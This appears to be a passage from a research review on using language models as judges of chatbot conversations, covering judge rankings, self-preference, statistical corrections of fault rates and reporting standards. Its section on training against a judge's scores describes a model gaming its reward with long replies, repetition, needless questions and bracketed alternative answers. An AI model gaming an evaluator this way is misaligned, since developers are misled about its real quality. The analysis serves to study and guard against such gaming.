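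None of the new prompts made Opus 4.7 as accurate as Sonnet 4.6 or its predecessor, Opus 4.6. Tang and colleagues conclude that better prompts can't make up for a lack of capability, and that developers should switch judges instead of rewriting prompts. That is sensible advice for anyone using Opus 4.7 for this task, but it has less support as a general rule because the researchers tried the new prompts on only one model.

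The researchers suggest that Opus 4.7 reasoned too little, so lack of capability may be the wrong explanation. Opus 4.7 adjusts how long it reasons, whereas Opus 4.6 had a fixed budget. It produced an average of 549 tokens (words or parts of words) per item, compared with 934 for GPT-5.5 and 1,723 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Making it reason for longer might help, but the main comparison didn't test this because it left every model's reasoning at its default setting.

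More reasoning doesn't reliably produce a better judge, however. Several judges in the middle of the ranking used 7,000 to 10,000 tokens per item. Results were also mixed in the six-language MEDAL test, where the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 did better than DeepSeek-V3 but OpenAI's o3 did worse than GPT-4.1. These models may differ in much more than how long they reason, so a better test would be to run one model on the same conversations with several reasoning budgets.

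The ranking of judges also depends on whether they compare conversations or score them one at a time. Tang and colleagues had all 21 models separately score each conversation in 100 pairs from 1 to 10. The ranking of judges based on these scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.809 with the ranking based on comparisons of the same pairs of conversations. Kendall's tau was 0.660, so the two methods put about one in six pairs of judges in opposite orders. Some of this disagreement is probably due to chance, since 100 pairs of conversations is a small sample.

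The scores also show which judges can tell a good conversation from a bad one without seeing both. The prompt told judges to give a 10 only to a faultless conversation and suggested 4 to 6 for one with a clear but moderate fault. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the better conversations more than 4 points higher on average than the worse ones, which is about the gap the instructions call for. The three weakest judges had an average gap of less than 1 point. A good result on pairs doesn't guarantee useful individual scores, so a developer who plans to score conversations individually would benefit from testing candidate judges this way.

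### The advantage of judging one's own text

GPT-5.5 wrote and checked the RankJudge conversations, which may have helped it rank second as a judge. To test this, Tang and colleagues had Opus 4.7 write a smaller set from the same sources. GPT-5.5 fell from 2nd to 7th, and Opus 4.7 rose from 11th to 3rd. The other 19 judges stayed in nearly the same order (Spearman correlation 0.979), with Gemini 3.1 Pro first both times.

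These changes in rank look larger than they are because the judges originally in 3rd to 9th place were within 93 points of each other. If the other judges' ratings stayed the same, GPT-5.5 lost about 200 points, which cuts its odds of success to roughly a third, and Opus 4.7 gained about 200, which roughly triples its odds. The new set had only 107 usable pairs, so the exact ranks are uncertain. But chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, since only the two writers moved much and each did better on its own text.

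Tang and colleagues call this self-preference, which usually means that a judge favours its own text over someone else's. That can't quite be what happened here, because the same model wrote both conversations in each pair, and a preference for its own writing would have applied to both.

A likelier explanation is that the judge and the writer use the same criteria for each fault. When GPT-5.5 writes an evasive reply, the correct answer depends on what it counts as evasion, and it applies the same criteria when it judges. It may also be good at detecting where a reply departs from its usual style. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

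The swap also makes it less likely that Opus 4.7 had reached the limit of its ability. With the original prompt, it did better than all but two judges on conversations it had written itself. It may have struggled with GPT-5.5's conversations partly because the two models interpreted the faults differently.

Developers often use one model both to write test cases and to judge them, which could make the judge look better than it is. *SIT-Eval*, published in October 2026, validated its judge this way. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, played the student and the tutor in the test dialogues and then judged the tutor's replies. Human experts found errors in under 1% of the items they checked, so the labels seem sound. But the judge may have recognized faults more easily in its own writing than it would have in another tutor's.

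The spoken-dialogue study *Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem* largely avoids this problem because its judges were Claude models, the speakers were speech models from other developers, and the transcripts did not identify the speakers.

### Why some judges agree so well with people

That study also has some of the best results for recent judges. Claude Opus 5 matched the human experts' majority verdict in nearly nine out of ten cases when judging whether a speech model had stayed in an assigned role, such as a doctor examining a patient, during a one-minute conversation. Across the full study, Opus 5 judged that the models had stayed in role about 60% of the time, so a judge that always answered "yes" would have done much worse, whereas it would score well in a test where faults are rare.

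The judges could answer "yes", "partly" or "no", and the researchers counted "partly" as "yes" when measuring agreement. On the three-level scale, Opus 5's answers had a Spearman correlation of 0.74 with the experts' answers, though the experts used "partly" less often. Opus 5 may be a slightly better judge than Claude Sonnet 5, but it agreed with the experts on only six more of the 140 cases.

Much older models have done about as well on an even narrower task. *NC-Bench* (Moore, An and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots respond with the right kind of conversational act. For example, a user who asks "What did you say?" wants a repetition, and one who says "Got it" doesn't want another explanation. The judge labels the chatbot's reply as a repetition, a paraphrase, an answer or another type of act, and fixed rules turn this label into a pass or fail.

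A human annotator labelled 60 replies to check the judge, the November 2024 version of Mistral Large. The judge agreed with the annotator on 95% of the pass-or-fail results, a kappa of 0.899. Llama 3.3 70B, also from 2024, had a nearly identical kappa of 0.897. Agreement on the detailed labels was lower, with kappas of 0.749 for Mistral Large and 0.824 for Llama. Many of the disagreements over labels did not change the pass-or-fail result, because the rules often accept several kinds of reply.

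With only sixty replies, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 86% to 98%. There was only one annotator, so it isn't clear how well two people would agree. The sample included extra replies from the situations where chatbots fail most, and the kappa implies that roughly half of the replies passed, so the judge can't have done well just by passing everything.

Much of this success probably comes from asking narrow questions whose answers are visible in the transcript. To tell a repetition from a paraphrase, a judge only has to compare two sentences. It doesn't have to infer what the user felt or retrieve a remark from 20 turns earlier. Models from 2024 did this very well, which suggests that the form of the question can matter more than the strength of the judge.

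The spoken-dialogue study provides some further evidence, because Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 answered several different questions about its conversations:

| Question | Cases | Agreement between Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two options did the speakers choose, if they reached a decision? | 387 | 100.0% |
| Which of five candidates did they choose, if they reached a decision? | 541 | 95.2% |
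| Did the speaker stay in role while the partner kept changing the subject? | 1,080 | 93.3% |
| Did the partner grant the speaker's request? | 1,080 | 89.9% |
| Did the speaker stay in role with a cooperative partner? | 2,160 | 86.6% |
| Did the speaker make the request? | 1,080 | 86.2% |
| Did the speakers reach a decision between the two options? | 1,080 | 85.8% |

The judges always agreed on which option the speakers had chosen, but in about one conversation in seven they disagreed on whether there had been a decision. Sonnet 5 more often counted implied requests, hedged agreements and unclear decisions. Even a narrow question can therefore leave room for disagreement about what counts. The table shows only agreement between two related models, which could share the same mistakes. The researchers compared the judges with people only on whether speakers had stayed in role.

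SIT-Eval shows more directly that a precise question isn't always enough. Its 12 rules for tutors are yes-or-no criteria that the researchers designed to be unambiguous. Sonnet 4.5 was right in 84.4% of 3,145 judgments, but its accuracy varied widely between rules. It was 100% on a rule about emotional intelligence and 99% on one about not getting distracted. On not revealing information it was only 77%, and on explaining things in a way that suits the student it was 72%. About 70% of the errors came from being too strict. (The paper also mentions an overall accuracy of 92.6% without explaining the difference, but the counts support 84.4%.)

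To decide whether a tutor has revealed too much, a judge has to work out what the student already knows and how much of the solution is left. The perfect score on emotional intelligence comes from only 78 cases, and a model wrote the bad replies to break the rules, so subtler failures by real tutors could be harder to catch.

Judges can also do well on broad questions if the differences in quality are obvious. In *MultiTalk*, two 2026 models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5 27B, scored speech models on their contributions to long group conversations. Their overall scores had Spearman correlations of 0.898 and 0.846 with human scores, even though the criteria included general qualities such as relevance and awareness of the group. But the five speech models' averages ranged from only 2.5 to 13.2 out of 100, compared with 68.7 for people. A judge could get a high correlation by separating replies that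 made some sense from those that made almost none.

Newer models can still judge poorly when the differences are subtle and the question is broad. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Flash agreed poorly with people on social group conversations, where they preferred remarks that sounded like an AI assistant. They are newer than the judges in NC-Bench, but their question was much harder. A fair test of how much the question matters would give the same judges both broad and narrow questions about the same conversations.

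None of these studies included models from the newer Claude Fable 5, GPT-6 or Gemini 4 families. These models may well find more faults, but Opus 4.7 was a worse judge than its predecessor, so it would be risky to assume that they do. Adding them to RankJudge would take fairly little testing, because when Tang and colleagues recalculated the ranking from a random 10% of the results, it still had a correlation above 0.95 with the full ranking. A fair comparison would need new conversations if one of the new models came from the same developer as the model that wrote the current ones and interpreted the faults in the same way.

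## Using the judgments as measurements

Developers usually judge individual replies to find out how often a chatbot contradicts itself, whether a new version is better than the last one, or which conversations a person should look at. A judge that is adequate for one of these purposes may be useless for another.

### From flags to a fault rate

Let p be the true share of a chatbot's replies that have some fault. A judge with sensitivity Se correctly flags p × Se of all replies. It also wrongly flags a share 1 − Sp of the faultless ones, where Sp is its specificity. The total share it flags is

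q = p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp)

On the ABC-Eval conversations, GPT-3.5's self-contradiction labels work out to a sensitivity of about 0.36 and a specificity of about 0.86. Humans marked about 6% of the replies, so

q = 0.06 × 0.36 + 0.94 × 0.14 = 0.153

A true rate of 6% therefore shows up as 15%, and a chatbot that never contradicted itself would still score 14%.

Real improvements are also hard to see. The formula can be rearranged as

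q = (1 − Sp) + p × (Se + Sp − 1)

The last bracket is Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags faulty and faultless replies equally often. For GPT-3.5 it is 0.22, so a change of one percentage point in the true rate changes the score by only 0.22 points. If a team cut its chatbot's contradiction rate from 6% to 3%, the score would fall from 15.3% to 14.7%.

A judge can also make a chatbot look better than it is. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the raw score is too high when the true rate is below (1 − Sp) / (2 − Se − Sp) and too low when it is above, where Se is the judge's sensitivity and Sp its specificity. For GPT-3.5 this threshold is about 18%, and a true rate of 50% would appear as 25%.

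Anyone who knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity can remove the bias by solving for p:

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Lee and colleagues apply it to LLM judges. With GPT-3.5's figures, (0.153 − 0.14) / 0.22 gives back roughly 6%. If the judge flagged only 12% of another chatbot's replies, the formula would give an impossible rate of −9%. A negative result suggests that the judge raises fewer false alarms on the new chatbot's replies than on the labelled ones.

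The corrected rate can be very uncertain even when nothing has gone wrong. Its approximate variance, from Lee and colleagues, is

variance = [q(1 − q) / n + (1 − p)² × Sp(1 − Sp) / m₀ + p² × Se(1 − Se) / m₁] / J²

Here n is the number of replies judged, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of faultless and faulty replies that people labelled to measure the judge's errors. Suppose a developer measures GPT-3.5's error rates on the 1,634 ABC-Eval replies and uses them to correct its judgments of 10,000 replies by a different chatbot. If the corrected rate is 6%, the 95% margin of error is about 8.5 points. Having GPT-3.5 judge more replies would barely narrow the margin, because most of the uncertainty comes from the estimate of specificity. If people had instead labelled 1,634 of the new chatbot's own replies, simply counting the faulty ones would have given a margin of 1.2 points.

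Lee and colleagues examine when a corrected judge is worth using by comparing it with a direct count that uses the same number of human labels. If sensitivity and specificity are equal and the judge can read unlimited replies, their condition requires both to be at least 85% when half the replies are faulty, and about 95% when 6% are. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers, and none was good enough to beat human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

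### When the judge's errors differ between systems

The correction is attractive mainly because one set of human labels could serve for many chatbots. This works only if the judge's error rates are the same for all of them. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) states this assumption. It measured GPT-5.4's sensitivity (0.871) and specificity (0.968) on 164 pairs of review comments and used them to correct the model's verdicts on 65,704 pairs.

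Chatbots differ in ways that could easily break the assumption. GPT-3.5 sometimes attributed a user's remark to the chatbot and then reported a self-contradiction. A chatbot that often refers back to what users have said would give it more chances to make this mistake, without contradicting itself any more often. Suppose this lowers the judge's specificity by two points:

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
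|---|---|---|
| True fault rate | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Judge's sensitivity | 36% | 36% |
| Judge's specificity | 86% | 84% |
| Replies flagged | 15.3% | 17.2% |
| Fault rate after correction with A's error rates | 6.0% | 14.5% |

The two chatbots are equally good. Their raw scores differ by only 1.9 points, but after the correction B appears to have 8.5 points more faults. Dividing by a J of 0.22 magnifies both the real signal and any mismatch about four and a half times.

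*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows this happening with real models, though on exam questions instead of conversations. Two judges decided whether Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B had answered correctly. In biology, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate, but the judges' raw verdicts put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. A correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 33.0 and 21.8 points behind, with confidence intervals that excluded zero. Both judges were much worse at assessing Gemma 3's answers than Qwen 2.5's. For one judge, Mistral Large, J was 0.09 on Gemma 3 and 0.38 on Qwen 2.5.

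A developer could have spotted the problem in biology by measuring J separately for each model, as Fiedler recommends. The warning signs were much weaker in mathematics, where the two models were almost equally accurate and the differences in J were small enough to be due to chance. The shared correction still put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 and 5.7 points, again with intervals that excluded zero.

Equal values of J don't guarantee that a shared correction is safe. If the judge's sensitivity on chatbot B were 38% instead of 36%, J would be 0.22 for both chatbots, but B's corrected fault rate would be even further off, at about 15%. Fiedler therefore treats a small difference in J as necessary but not sufficient for a shared correction, and advises reporting sensitivity and specificity too.

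If the judge's specificity is around 86%, people would have to label about 2,300 faultless replies from each chatbot to measure the difference in specificity between two chatbots with a margin of error of two percentage points. With that many labels, a developer could compare the chatbots' fault rates directly, without the judge.

### Labelling a sample of each system's own replies

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, offer a way to use a judge without assuming anything about its errors. The judge reads all the replies, people label a random sample of them, and the difference between human and judge on the sample corrects the overall score:

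estimate = judge's rate on all replies + (human rate on the sample − judge's rate on the sample)

Suppose the judge flags 15.3% of a chatbot's replies. In a random sample of 500 replies, the judge flags 80 (16.0%) and people flag 32 (6.4%). The corrected estimate is 15.3 + (6.4 − 16.0) = 5.7%. This correction works whatever caused the judge's errors, because the sample measures their net effect on this chatbot's rate.

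The method can still waste human labels if the judge is poor, since its noise enters the estimate. *PPI++* (2023), a later version, deals with this by adding a weight, λ:

estimate = human rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on all replies − judge's rate on the sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 leaves the judge out. The best value is approximately p(1 − p) × J / (q(1 − q)), which is about 0.1 for GPT-3.5 on self-contradiction. With that value, the estimate in the example is 6.4 + 0.1 × (15.3 − 16.0), or 6.3%, almost the same as the human count.

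The next table compares approximate 95% margins of error when a chatbot's true fault rate is 6%, humans have labelled 500 randomly chosen replies, and only the judge has read a further 10,000. The better judge is hypothetical, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%.

| Method | With GPT-3.5's error rates | With the better judge |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | ±2.1 points | ±2.1 points |
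| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±14.6 points | ±1.6 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±3.6 points | ±1.5 points |
| PPI++ | ±2.1 points | ±1.3 points |

A judge as poor as GPT-3.5 adds almost nothing to the 500 labels, and with two of the methods it makes the estimate worse. With PPI++, the better judge narrows the margin of error as much as labelling about 800 more replies would.

In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma 3 ahead, but it estimated the lead at between 13 and 15 points when the true lead was 4.8. Three of its four confidence intervals excluded the true value. An unlucky choice of questions to label may explain the error, since PPI++ relies almost entirely on the labelled sample when the judge is this weak.

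Lee and colleagues object that prediction-powered inference can be biased when the labelled sample has a different mix of good and bad replies from the full set. This can happen because developers often collect extra faulty examples to study a judge's mistakes. In a simulation, they held the judge's error rates fixed and varied the share of correct answers in the labelled set from 25% to 75%, while keeping the share in the test set at 50%. Of the methods compared, only the Rogan–Gladen correction remained unbiased.

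Rogan–Gladen still works when faults become more or less common, but not when the judge's error rates change. Prediction-powered inference needs fresh random labels whenever the system changes. Two chatbots will often differ in both their fault rates and the judge's error rates, so PPI++ with a separate random sample from each seems the safer choice for comparing them. Rogan–Gladen makes more sense for following one chatbot over time, if its style of conversation stays much the same.

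Neither method can correct the bias from using the judge's own flags to choose which replies people label, unless the calculation accounts for that choice. If people label only the replies the judge flagged, they never see the faults it missed, so its sensitivity looks perfect.

### Judging items and ranking systems

A judge with mediocre agreement on individual conversations can still rank systems well, because random errors shrink when averaged. The judges that Badawi and colleagues tested on mental-health support were typically off by about 0.85 points on a single reply, even after allowing for their general leniency. If these errors are random, an average over 1,000 replies would typically be off by less than 0.03 points, but averaging doesn't reduce a bias towards one system's style.

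King and Flanigan (2026), in *Dialogue-SWEBench*, report both kinds of agreement for the same judge, Gemma 4 31B. They combined four language models with three agent designs to make 12 coding assistants, which solved programming problems by talking to a simulated user. People rated 30 of each assistant's conversations. On coherence, the judge's weighted kappa with the human ratings was only 0.51, but it put 84.3% of pairs of assistants in the same order as people did. On naturalness, its kappa was 0.70 and its order matched people's for every pair.

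These percentages cover only pairs whose human ratings differed by a statistically significant amount. Twelve assistants make 66 pairs, of which 51 qualified for coherence and 42 for naturalness. The percentages therefore leave out the closest pairs, which are often the ones a developer has to choose between. The judge also reversed the order of eight pairs on coherence where people saw a clear difference.

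*Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) makes a similar point about search engines. Adding more systems of widely varying quality raises a judge's rank correlation, even if the judge can't tell the best systems apart. The high correlations in *MultiTalk* are probably an example of this.

Rankings can also depend on which judge a developer picks. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) had five judges decide 4,000 head-to-head comparisons between nine systems, and compared their rankings with those from human votes. Two judges had a Kendall's tau of 0.889, meaning they reversed 2 of the 36 pairs of systems. Two others had 0.667 (6 pairs), and the fifth had 0.167 (15 pairs). Two inexpensive judges, Haiku and Flash-Lite, agreed with people better than Anthropic's larger Opus and Sonnet. A majority vote of all five had a tau of 0.778, lower than the best single judges.

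The study also simulated judges that made the same number of errors but at random. For every judge, the real tau was within the range that random errors would produce. A ranking of nine systems is too short to show whether a judge is biased or merely noisy. This matters because more data removes only the noise.

Even a correct ranking may measure the wrong thing. In *ToolTurns*, nine models held conversations in which a simulated user made three related requests, and a judge scored both the quality of the dialogue and whether the assistant had fulfilled each request. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.23. GPT-5.4-mini came first on quality but second to last on fulfilling requests, at 56.3%. GLM-5.2 came seventh on quality but second on requests, at 67.9%. GPT-5.4-mini made the fewest tool calls, which helped its efficiency score. In one conversation, it scored 0.925 out of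 1 for quality but failed all three requests.

The correlation of 0.23 depends heavily on one model, GPT-5.4-mini, and rises to 0.64 across the other eight when it is left out. The quality score is also a weighted mixture of five aspects, which are not equally relevant to success. Ranking the models by correctness alone gives a correlation of 0.60 with fulfilled requests, while ranking by efficiency alone gives 0.15.

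A low correlation doesn't mean that the quality scores were wrong either, since an assistant can be pleasant to deal with and still fail. The success scores came from the same LLM judge and contain errors of their own. The judge saw only the tool results for the request it was scoring, so it could penalize an assistant for correctly reusing something it had looked up earlier. But the result does show that developers who want to know whether users got what they asked for should measure that directly.

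### Consistent judges that disagree with people

Developers often check a judge by running it twice, since this requires no human labels. This tests whether the judge is consistent, but a consistent judge can make the same mistake every time. For example, the models that rated participants' comfort with a robot gave consistent ratings that were too high.

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) tested two small models that run on a local computer. The models scored 300 answers from 0 to 100, three times each. Nine people also scored the answers, which came from a version of GPT-2, a very weak model by current standards.

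| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score on all three runs | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with average human score | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average difference from human score | +23.0 points | +9.5 points |

The more consistent judge was the less accurate one. Human disagreement can't explain the low correlations, because pairs of annotators had an average correlation of 0.967, which is very high for scores on a 100-point scale, even with such uneven answers. Tiwari's test shows that a judge can be consistent without being accurate. But its exact figures are weak evidence of how a current model would judge a conversation, because the test used single answers and both judges are small and old.

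Agreement between different judges is somewhat better evidence than agreement between repeated runs of one judge, but different judges may still make the same mistakes. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), 32 models judged whether one sentence followed from another. On one of the three datasets, all 32 disagreed with the human label on the same 38 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such items would have been far below one. Some of these items may just have been hard or wrongly labelled, but agreement among the 32 models is still much weaker evidence than agreement among 32 independent judges would be.

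Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, found a similar pattern when GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro judged how thoroughly another model had reasoned about human-rights cases. The judges agreed with one another more (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.41) than three senior law students did (0.09), but the correlations between their scores and the students' average scores were only 0.16 to 0.33. The researchers conclude that the judges were reliable but not valid.

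That conclusion goes further than the data allow. If the alpha of 0.09 reflects the reliability of one student's scores, even a perfect judge would correlate only about 0.48 with the average of three students. GPT-5.5's correlation of 0.33 is about two thirds of that. The students' scores were usually within a point of each other, but nearly all were close to the top of the scale, which left little variation for any judge to match. The study shows that agreement among judges can't replace a comparison with people, but it is only weak evidence that these judges were wrong.

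### Training on a judge's scores

When a developer trains a model on a judge's scores, the model learns to produce whatever the judge rewards, including what it rewards by mistake. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, for example, trained Qwen2.5-3B to predict what a person would say next in an everyday conversation. The model wrote 16 replies for each conversation, and a judge compared them with what the person had really said, giving up to one point for having the same meaning and up to one for containing all the same information. Training made the higher-scoring replies more likely.

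The researchers also trained models directly on the real human replies, without a judge. They tried both approaches with and without letting the model reason before replying. Two people then compared 100 replies from each model with the real ones, without knowing which was which, and chose the more appropriate reply in each pair. A model whose replies were as good as the real ones would win about half the time.

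| Model | Judge's score at end of training (maximum 2) | Average log-probability of real replies | Wins against real replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | not given | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Trained on judge's scores | about 1.4 | −4.4 | none |
| Trained on judge's scores, with reasoning | about 1.8 | −10.2 | none |
| Trained on real replies | not used | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Trained on real replies, with reasoning | not used | −1.24 | 49.75% |

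A log-probability closer to zero means the model gives the real replies a higher probability. The judge's scores rose throughout training while the model got worse at the task. Reasoning raised the scores further and made the predictions much worse, though reasoning helped when the model trained on real replies.

The fall in log-probability is not conclusive by itself, because training on any kind of score tends to concentrate a model on a few high-scoring replies and make the many other things a person might say less likely. The human comparisons don't have this problem, and they also show a decline. The model's reply beat the real one more than a third of the time before training, but never afterwards.

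The trained models wrote very long replies, repeated recent lines, restated details nobody had questioned and asked needless questions. Some put several alternative replies in brackets, presumably so that one would match. When the researchers filtered out the simpler tricks and added a reward based on length, the models developed others.

The researchers had tried to choose sensible criteria, keeping only the two on which Claude Opus 4.5's scores had a correlation above 0.5 with human ratings. But they checked this on only 50 examples, and the judge they used in training was another copy of Qwen2.5-3B. They chose it because its scores on those two criteria had correlations above 0.5 with Claude's. This is weak evidence that Qwen agrees with people, because its scores could correlate at 0.5 with Claude's, and Claude's at 0.5 with human ratings, even if Qwen's didn't correlate with human ratings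 at all.

A stronger judge might have done better. The tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, but the researchers never trained a model against it, so nobody knows which weaknesses training would have exposed. Even a thorough check of the judge before training would have used ordinary replies, which rarely contain five bracketed alternatives. Training moves a model towards replies the judge overrates, so a judge's error rates before training are a poor guide to its error rates afterwards.

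### What a validation needs to report

For any of these uses, the human labels should come from the kind of conversation the judge will assess. Bavaresco and colleagues found that GPT-4o's ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.69 on one collection of everyday conversations and at 0.22 on another, in which speakers had assigned personas. The human upper bounds were 0.79 and 0.61, so human disagreement explains only part of the drop.

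A developer also needs to know whether the judge's disagreements with people are larger than people's disagreements with each other. This comparison is more informative than a correlation alone. In *BenGER*, Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) had three people independently grade each of 45 answers to German law problems and tested whether an LLM judge could replace one of the graders. Two judges from different developers passed this test on the answers that people had written.

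A report comparing systems should give the number of systems the judge ranked, how far apart they were, and, separately, the judge's accuracy on close pairs. If the judge gives yes-or-no labels, the report also needs its sensitivity and specificity for each system, with confidence intervals, because an overall figure could hide the kind of difference that made chatbot B look worse than chatbot A. Repeating the comparison with a judge from another developer also helps, partly because of self-preference. If the order changes, the systems may be too close to separate.

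**Estimating fault rates.** Readers need the raw rate, the corrected rate, the name of the correction, and an explanation of how people chose which replies to label. The confidence interval has to include the uncertainty from both the human-labelled sample and the judge's score. Replies from the same conversation tend to share faults, so anyone who calculates the interval by resampling should resample whole conversations. The report should also give an estimate based on human labels alone, so readers can see whether using the judge improved the estimate.

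**Monitoring single conversations.** Here the most useful figure is the share of flags that are correct, which depends on how common the fault is:

share of flags that are correct = p × Se / (p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp))

When GPT-3.5 flags a reply as self-contradictory, the chance that the reply contradicts itself is about 14%. A pass from GPT-3.5 is also weak evidence, since it raises the chance that a reply is free of self-contradiction only from 94% to about 95.5%.

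Even a good judge produces mostly false alarms when a fault is rare. Suppose 10 in 10,000 conversations contain dangerous advice, and the judge has 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity. It will flag about 209 conversations, of which 9 are dangerous. Reading all 209 to find those 9 may well be worthwhile, but an operator who shut down every flagged conversation would be wrong 96% of the time.

Dangerous conversations that the judge misses are harder to deal with, because nobody will read them. A random sample of 500 conversations would probably contain no dangerous ones, so developers can't use it to estimate how many the judge misses. They need a separate collection of known cases, including subtle ones, and should say where it came from. Planted faults can help, but if they are more obvious than real ones, they will make the judge seem better at catching faults than it is.

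**Training.** Besides measuring the judge's agreement with people before training, the developer should have people rate replies from several points during training, without telling them which version wrote each reply, and report those ratings next to the judge's scores. Average length, repetition and the number of questions are easy to track and would have revealed several of the tricks in the dialogue experiment. A second judge not used in the reward can give an early warning, though it may share the first one's weaknesses. If the judge's scores keep rising while human ratings level off or fall, the developer should stop training on that judge.
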